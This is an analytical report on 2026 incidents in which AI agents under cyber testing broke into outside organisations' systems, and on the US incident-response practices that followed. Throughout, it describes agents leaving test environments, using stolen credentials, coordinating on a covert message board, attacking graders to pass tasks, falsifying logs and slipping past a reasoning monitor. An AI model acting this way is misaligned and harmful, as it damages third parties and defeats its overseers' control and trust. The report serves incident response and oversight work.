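In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the fullest accounts. In most of the cases they describe, the developer told the victims within days of realising what its agents had done. Discovering the break-ins took far longer, up to three months for the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July and at least six months for another it found in August.

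### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into its production systems while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

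Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. The company had also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

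On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

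The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. They could do this quickly because the victim had noticed the attack and announced it. A small company with no security team would have had no evidence to compare.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had signs of trouble about eight weeks earlier:

- **12–13 May.** Agents in a training run began leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. One used a Hugging Face user's credential, which it had found exposed, to look for a missing file.
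- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet without permission and used six more exposed Hugging Face credentials. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4–5 July.** The agents' activity crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it.
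- **7–8 July.** OpenAI restarted the cyber evaluations, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

The 27 June advice makes more sense if the staff treated the alert as an ordinary security matter. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, and the responders had established that no outsider was involved.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. One team had made a finding in May, but it never reached the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity with the July attack. Hugging Face and the owners of the exposed credentials would presumably still have wanted to know about the May activity, but the report mentions no warning to them before July.

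The agents also stored stolen material in a stranger's account on a service that OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. In its section on these third parties, OpenAI doesn't say when it told them.

Shutting down the agents also took longer than a playbook writer might expect. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running. An instruction to "stop the model" is hard to carry out without an up-to-date list of where its copies are running.

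By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what its agents had done. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

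Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their answers. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the marking worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, checking beforehand that every task could be solved in the permitted way would have removed much of the motive.

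The figures are fairly reliable. At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

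METR is less sure about what the attacking agents were thinking. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents tended to accept the attackers' view of events and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but couldn't rule it out. Some of the attacking agents had also learned to falsify parts of their logs. METR found only small falsifications, in about 7% of transcripts, but more successful ones would be harder to find.

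For incident response, the biggest limitation of METR's investigation is its scope. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The 27 June alert falls within those dates, but METR was studying the agents, and its seven questions do not include why staff let the run continue. The public has only OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what, and when. METR did not check that account and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

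OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Government institutes face the same pressure when they rely on voluntary access.

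### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on Thursday 23 July, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by Friday Anthropic had identified break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. On Monday it notified Irregular, the testing firm whose environments it had used, and contacted the three organisations, though it couldn't reach one of them at first. It made the incidents public on Thursday 30 July.

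All three incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company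 was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. They depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them, and Anthropic might not have looked if Hugging Face hadn't noticed anything either. The count of three affected organisations may also be too low, because 14 other systems ran the malicious package. Anthropic told the registry that had hosted the package, but didn't say in its July account whether anyone contacted the owners of those systems.

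### A fourth incident and a changed explanation

The first search had missed some runs with internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic reported the incident on 9 September in a longer assessment and said it had already notified all the affected parties. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also covers the assessment.

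Anthropic had meanwhile widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out less serious cases, and the reviewer was a version of the model under investigation.

The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July the company had called them closer to operational failures than model failures, on the grounds that Claude believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks Claude was biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it, and was reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concedes that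 it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. In July it had also presented the internal model's decision to stop as encouraging, but that decision may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

The new assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post doesn't mention. A company needs to learn that its records were deleted sooner than it needs to learn why. Anthropic may have told the company privately, but the difference between the two accounts shows why whoever sends a first notification should promise a second. Publishing an incomplete account in July was still better than waiting until September to tell anyone.

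Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, had written to Anthropic on 10 August and found its reply insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not fully explained when its staff must escalate an incident or report it to victims and the government, and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He also asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Anthropic had already found the fourth by then, but made it public only a week later. It may have wanted to reach the victims first, which would be a good reason for a short delay.

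### Incidents at a testing firm and a government institute

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that Irregular built. Google and Meta also had cases involving Irregular, though it is unclear when the two developers and anyone affected found out. A fault at a firm like this can affect several developers at once, so whoever finds it first should warn the firm immediately. Anthropic took four days, including a weekend, to go from its first suspicious transcripts to notifying Irregular. An earlier warning could have helped any other client running a test in a similar environment that weekend.

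UK AISI's incident came from 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI reported this publicly on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking that the environment was sealed would not have helped. They needed a way to notice when the model exceeded its limits and to stop it at once.

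UK AISI began these runs four days after OpenAI's public disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations. It is unclear whether Anthropic had told UK AISI about its suspicions by then. Developers and institutes regularly exchange findings about models, and they ought to be at least as quick to warn each other when the tests themselves become dangerous.

METR (2026) has also made an initial scan of its own evaluations, and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

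### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI model gained access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the intrusion. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, 15 days before the government heard, describes the agents' use of other organisations' systems but doesn't mention the portal. OpenAI may have left the portal out because it had no connection with the attack. But if OpenAI already knew, the government should have heard sooner, and if it didn't, five weeks of intensive investigation had not uncovered an intrusion into a foreign government's system.

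This is probably the most important of the 2026 incidents for a state, even if the portal held nothing sensitive. Australia's playbooks could not have helped during those 84 days unless its staff had detected the access themselves. If they had, they might have mistaken it for the work of a hostile state.

### How long the victims waited

| Incident | When it happened | Developer or tester knew | Affected party told | Public told | From incident to notification |
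|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; early signs from May | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from the first break-in |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July for two; later for the third | 30 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Six to eight months |
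| UK AISI and Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Unclear | 4 August | Unclear |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | By 6 October | 84 days |

Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and needed OpenAI only to learn who had attacked it. In the other incidents, the victims had noticed nothing.

Most of the known delay came before the developer realised that there had been an incident. Anthropic suspected nothing for about three months, then took three days to notify two of its victims. Most legal deadlines start only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so a shorter deadline would have saved Anthropic's victims a few days at most. Such deadlines also do little when a developer rarely reads its logs, because it may never discover the incident. A duty to review test logs within, say, a week would have helped the organisations in the table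 more, although it would be expensive for companies that run millions of tests.

People can also disagree about what counts as awareness. Some OpenAI employees saw agents on the internet in late May, and others saw them attacking an internal service in June, but nobody connected the two until July. The company could honestly say it learned of the incident on 20 July, but a regulator could fairly argue that its staff knew enough weeks earlier.

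### Pauses in testing and training

Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described a narrower pause, limited to the higher-risk environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error. It had restarted most of these environments by 31 August. It also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones.

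Some of the measures Anthropic lists in the same post were not responses to these incidents. It had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms.

During the pause, Anthropic built a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In later checks, Anthropic found that its live monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

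That result is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had improved the system with the incident in mind, so catching it is an easy test. A different model with a more persuasive excuse might still get past the system.

### New conditions for outside testers

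Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows itself. The main ones are:

- The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
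- They should confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions should state what is in and out of scope, and give limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" still works if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to think that everything it finds is part of the game.
- A monitor that knows the scope should watch the run, end it if the model goes outside and tell a person.

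If a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. This condition fits the UK AISI incident, and it could rule out some realistic tests.

The practices are sensible, and following them would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. They are much less specific about what should happen after a monitor raises an alert. They set no deadline for a testing firm to inform Anthropic and don't specify which of the two should contact an outside victim, though a short contract clause could settle this. Anthropic made contact when Irregular's environments failed, but a testing firm that discovers a break-in on its own might wait for its client to act while the client waits for more details.

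### OpenAI's new response procedure

OpenAI has made the clearest change to a response procedure. Its report describes an addition to its incident plan to cover model misbehaviour. The plan will list the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents communicating without permission, and name the teams that must take part. It will also specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

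Severe alerts from OpenAI's monitoring now page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The ExploitGym run of 27 June should have stopped under that rule, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. Pausing is now the default, so someone who is unsure at 3 am no longer has to justify an expensive interruption. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers.

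Much of this was unfinished in August, and OpenAI described several parts as things it "will" do. It plans to clarify who coordinates notifications to affected parties "where appropriate", but the report gives no deadline for those notifications. Regular exercises would show whether the 30-minute rule holds when a researcher's expensive experiment has an hour left to run.

### Evaluators inside the companies

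According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR may therefore be able to find out who saw what before July, which it could not do at OpenAI.

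In September both companies also promised to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator already at OpenAI in late May could have heard about the agents' message board from the team that noticed it, and asked who else knew. Investigators arrive after the damage, when logs may be incomplete and employees have had time to settle on a version of events.

How much difference this makes will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to do with such information. If they can only raise it with the company, they can still point out problems its staff have missed, which could have helped OpenAI in June. To help a victim like the Australian government, they would also need permission to tell it, or at least a regulator, if the company has not done so within a fixed number of days.

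## The US incident-response guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST's testing centre CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published a playbook for developers whose own AI agents go beyond their limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July fit that description.

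Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes guidance on securing test environments and calls it the government's most detailed on the subject. This guidance appears to be the *Key Practices* rather than a separate companion document. The passages he quotes are in the *Key Practices*, and NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists nothing else on test environments between late July and late November.

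### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' central term is "SI control incident". SI has been the official American abbreviation for AI since September. An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in control.

Those limits can be implicit. A developer's agent that logs into a stranger's server has exceeded them even if no written rule forbade it. An incident can also count without affecting anyone outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident on 26 May, when its agents reached the internet without permission and used other people's credentials. That was more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

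A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might try to leave its test environment and fail only because a server was down that night. Almost no reporting laws cover near-misses, although developers can learn from them exactly which control to repair.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or acts on a backdoor built into the model, the agencies count the action as instructed. They treat a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and the AI system as the source of a control incident. This distinction helps investigators decide where to look. If someone planted an instruction, they need to find that person, and existing procedures for intrusions cover this fairly well. If the action was uninstructed,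 the developer has to examine its own training, instructions and controls.

One event can still be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. A control incident may not involve hacking at all, such as when an agent makes payments or moves machinery without authorisation.

A specialist at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security, objects that the distinction is hard to apply, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي*. When an incident begins, investigators usually know which account the agent used, what that account could do and what is in the log, but not why the agent acted. This is true, but it's not a serious problem on the first night, because the duty officer has to stop the agent and save the logs in either case, and the incident can be classified later.

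Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to forward one file, and the agent also switches off its own logging without being told to. Switching off the logging should presumably count as uninstructed, even though forwarding the file does not. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval for an attack. That reply hardly directed the model to attack anyone, though a developer might call it an instruction.

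The definition leaves out the ordinary failures of a government chatbot. A chatbot that wrongly tells claimants they don't qualify for a benefit has not exceeded any limit on its actions, so this playbook is little help to the office that runs the chatbot.

### Ten practices in five stages

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel readiness |
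| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The technical controls mostly follow ordinary security practice, with agents given only the access they need and any network traffic sent through a monitored gateway. The agencies add that developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

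As part of the second practice, which concerns people, developers should decide in advance what counts as an incident or near-miss and how to score its severity. The agencies suggest that severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, but they leave severity scores for future work. An incident can be serious on one of these factors and minor on the other. An agent that tries to copy its own weights outside the company and fails has done no damage, but the attempt is alarming. An agent that emails 300 strangers by mistake has affected more people but is probably less worrying. If each developer combines the two factors into one number in its own way, a "severity 2" at one company will mean little at another. Separate scores for behaviour and damage would be easier to compare.

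The agencies say developers should also run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill that ends when somebody switches off the agent leaves out recovery and reporting. It would be better to continue until somebody has drafted the message to the victim, preferably with a colleague playing a victim who has never heard of the company. The same drill could test a decision tree, recommended by Saul (2026), that shows what a team can isolate without breaking a live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

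The agencies want independent assessors to review the controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents. Critics whom Johnson cites say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small non-profits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. METR knows how agents behave, but a firm that handles break-ins every week probably knows more about preserving evidence and contacting victims, so a developer could reasonably hire both.

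Johnson also reads the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. But the sentences Johnson quotes are about red-teaming. They advise developers to test their controls with both people and AI systems, and to use AI systems only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they went out of scope. The concern there is that an AI agent testing the controls may get past them.

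### An agent in a county's appointment system

Suppose a developer leaves an agent working overnight on a programming task, and somebody has left a network connection open by mistake. The agent needs a data file that is missing. It breaks into a small IT contractor's file store, finds a password there and uses it to log into a county health department's appointment server. It copies some files and installs a program that would let it back in.

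According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend using canaries to catch agents that have gone outside their intended limits. A canary can be a fake password that no legitimate task requires, which sets off an alert when an agent tries it. The agencies also recommend monitoring the model, the software that gives it tools, the machine it runs on and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and developers should assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

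The developer's system should automatically shut down the run and pause similar agents, which may have found the same open connection. The agencies also want a written shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, since staff might otherwise assume that no alerts means no problems.

The duty engineer then has to save evidence that an ordinary security team might not think of. A model in training keeps changing, so the version that entered the county's server may be gone by the afternoon unless somebody has saved its weights or an intermediate checkpoint. The engineer should also preserve the test environment, the network logs and the actions that the controls rejected, which show what else the agent tried. The logs should be hard to alter and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. People should verify the key facts, and models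 from a different family should cross-check them.

This could produce an enormous amount of material. BeyondTrust's research, which Lebanon24 also reports, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests. The agencies limit preservation to what an investigation needs, but nobody can be sure during an incident what that will be. The logs may also contain patients' names, in which case the developer would be keeping a copy of medical data that its agent took. National Law Review sensibly advises companies to reconcile these practices with their privacy and retention rules before an incident.

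The agencies also tell developers to revoke any credentials the agent obtained and remove whatever it installed. In this case the developer can do neither, because the password and the server belong to the county, so somebody has to call the health department that night. "Coordinate with affected parties" is the eighth of the ten practices, although the agencies say developers should consult all of them throughout an incident. A playbook based on this document should put the first call to a victim next to the shutdown step, because a tired engineer may follow the practices in order.

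### Conditions for a restart

By the next morning, a researcher will want to restart the run. The agencies set out several conditions:

- The developer rebuilds the model, its tools and its environment from copies that it has verified.
- It patches the weaknesses that the agent exploited, or reports them to someone who can.
- It checks that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work.
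- It verifies that the strengthened controls would have caught this incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions.
- It documents the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

Senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before anything resumes. These conditions would have helped OpenAI in July, when agents were back on the internet within a day of a restart.

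The replay is the most convincing of these checks, but it is easy to pass. It shows that the new monitor catches the old attack, though the next agent may do something different. A developer could make the check harder by changing details of the recording, or by asking a team that hasn't seen the new monitor to design a similar attack.

If an incident happens during training, the agencies also want recovery to be "training-safe". A model in training learns from what its developer rewards and penalises, so if the developer penalises only the runs in which a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor and keep breaking into servers. The recovery procedure therefore shouldn't reinforce the original behaviour or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. This practice probably draws least on ordinary incident response, because restoring a server from a backup doesn't involve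 training.

The developer should also write an after-action report. In the county's case, a useful report would explain who left the connection open, why nobody noticed, when each person learned of the break-in, and who will fix each problem and by when. The developer could also record what its investigation failed to establish, just as Cyber Storm's reports record what an exercise failed to test.

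National Law Review notes that the agencies don't mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to investigate and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may be good advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could keep the most useful document from the county. One solution is to write a factual timeline for sharing and put the legal analysis in a separate document.

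### Telling victims, the government and the public

Under the eighth practice, the developer notifies every organisation whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only used to reach other systems. Here that means the IT contractor as well as the county. The developer also gives their response teams timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with others in the supply chain, such as the firm that built the test environment. The transcripts could help the county a great deal, because it could read a record of what the agent did on its server instead of having to reconstruct the attack from whatever traces remain, as the victim of a human hacker must.

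The ninth practice begins with any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and the police. The developer should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's centre about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised servers wouldn't help another developer prevent the same behaviour. It is less clear what the two centres would do with a report about the county, or who would warn other health departments.

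The tenth practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. That wording gives a developer a lot of discretion to delay, which is sometimes justified. For example, an announcement could attract other attackers if the county hasn't yet changed its password.

The practices are all voluntary, and it is unclear whether any developer has adopted them in full. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark anyway, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, a developer that ignored the practices might have to justify that to a court or an insurer.

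### Does the guidance leave out the victims?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism is partly right, although he is an executive at a security company, and such companies have an interest in telling organisations that they are exposed.

The guidance's eighth practice is about victims, including organisations that a developer might otherwise overlook. The second practice tells developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. If the county noticed the intrusion first and traced it to the developer, it could send its evidence through one of these channels.

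But these are all instructions to the developer. The county might not use AI agents, so it would have no reason to read a document about training them. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, includes the missing question in a self-check, which asks whether an organisation's response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching its systems, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers. But the word "vendor" implies that the organisation already deals with the developer. Hugging Face was at least a well-known company in the same industry, whereas the county may never have had any contact with the developer.

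The health department would need three things that an ordinary intrusion plan may lack. Staff would need a way to confirm who is calling, because a stranger who calls at 3 am and says "our AI has your password" sounds like a scammer. They would need to know what to ask for, starting with the transcript and a list of the accounts the agent used. They would also need logs that go back far enough to cover an intrusion discovered months later. Anthropic discovered in August that its model had broken into outside systems in January, so an organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had nothing of its own to compare with the developer's account.

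BeyondTrust's specialist gives an example of how much depends on the account holder. OpenCode, which offers a hosted coding service, told some users that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to request it.

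SP 800-61 already covers most of what the county has to do after the call, and a page or two on dealing with a developer whose agent broke in would cover much of the rest. The agencies could also have set a deadline, in hours, for the first call to a victim. National Law Review, which goes through all ten practices, mentions no such deadline. But a deadline would help only once a developer knows what its agent has done, and in 2026 finding that out was usually the slow part.

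### Where the practices came from

The guidance officially originated in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to bring AI into existing incident-response doctrine and best practices. NIST held its workshop on 14 May 2026 as part of that work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October practices also draw on SP 800-61 and on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. Members of Task Group 8, a NIST consortium group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback.

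The workshop had more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November notice announcing the workshop summary, NIST IR 8621. IR 8621 records what participants said and what NIST plans to do next, while the practices themselves are in the October document. The practices deal with several problems that participants had raised. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants thought isolating one machine was not enough when an agent has access to many connected services. They also wanted tabletop exercises about agents that fail, and records of an agent's reasoning, which conventional monitoring may miss.

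In May, though, NIST's two planned workstreams did not include a separate document on agents in training. The summer's break-ins presumably explain why this one appeared first. The agencies mention "incidents" in their introduction without naming any, so the links to particular events are mostly inferences from the content:

| Practice | Closest precedent | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Drills and simulations | NIST's cybersecurity framework, on improvements from tests and exercises | The agencies cite it |
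| Severity criteria and inbound reporting channels | SP 800-61 | The agencies cite it |
| Limits on communication between agents | The message board that OpenAI's agents used | Inference; the agencies cite a general control |
| Clear instructions on the limits of a task | Anthropic's conditions for outside testers | Inference; the agencies cite nothing |
| Cross-checks by models from another family | METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack that Sol had joined | Inference |
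| Notice to organisations that were not the final target | The Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents broke into | Inference |

Some of these resemblances may be coincidental, since a competent security engineer could have thought of most of these practices without the summer's incidents. The cross-check by another family of models is less likely to be a coincidence, because the need for it becomes obvious mainly when investigators must rely on AI to read the transcripts.

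It is harder to find any influence from the 2024 tabletop exercises, although CISA ran them and helped write this document. The JCDC playbook that came out of them covers attacks on AI systems, which the new definition excludes. CAISSI's testing experience probably contributed more, but the agencies don't say which practices came from it.

### Playbooks from Japan and elsewhere

Japan AISI wrote its incident-response guide for policymakers and for organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and security teams. It would therefore suit the county better than the American document if the county ran its own AI system. The guide is based on the premise that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need to get better at detecting them and limiting the damage as well as preventing them. Its two criteria for judging a system are observability, or whether the team can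 see what the system is doing, and controllability, or whether the team can contain it.

The Japanese institute says that its guide isn't a list of best practices, so an organisation that wants step-by-step instructions for responding to an incident would have to write them itself. Raunak and Cihon listed the guide as a resource for the May workshop. The American authors could have borrowed its two criteria, which would also work well as headings for an assessment before a restart.

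CISA and the NSA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. National Law Review overlooks it in calling the October document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the May guidance has more than 100 recommendations for organisations that build, deploy or run agents, and advises them to start with low-risk tasks. A power company choosing its first agent should probably read the May guidance before the October document.

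*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), considers cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system and the consequences could be catastrophic. The October definition has a much lower threshold. This is useful because developers will have real incidents to practise on, and the people who handle them will know one another if something worse happens.

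Chinese authorities are extending the national emergency framework to AI. The framework has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that concrete mechanisms for the first two were still being developed. It suggests filling the gap with safety policies like those of frontier developers, in which tests for dangerous capabilities trigger planned measures. The American agencies started with developers, whereas China is starting with the state's emergency system and working out from there what developers should do.

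### The planned revision of SP 800-61

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61. IR 8621 warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

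Part B is the less certain of the two, but most government offices that use AI probably need it more, because SP 800-61 already covers much of what they would do after an attack on a chatbot. Part B would also be harder to write, because the right response to a malfunction depends on what the system does. Reopening benefit claims, for example, is very different from recalling a faulty medical summary.

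NIST also plans to consider whether its guidance on computer logs needs to cover AI, and to set up a community of interest that could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. These could include a county health department as well as the developers. NIST's notice of 2 November gives no date for the revision. In the meantime, agencies can act on another request from the May workshop, which was for contracts to specify when a supplier must tell its customer about an incident and who is responsible for what. An agency can add these terms when it next renews a contract, though they wouldn't cover a developer with which it has no contract.
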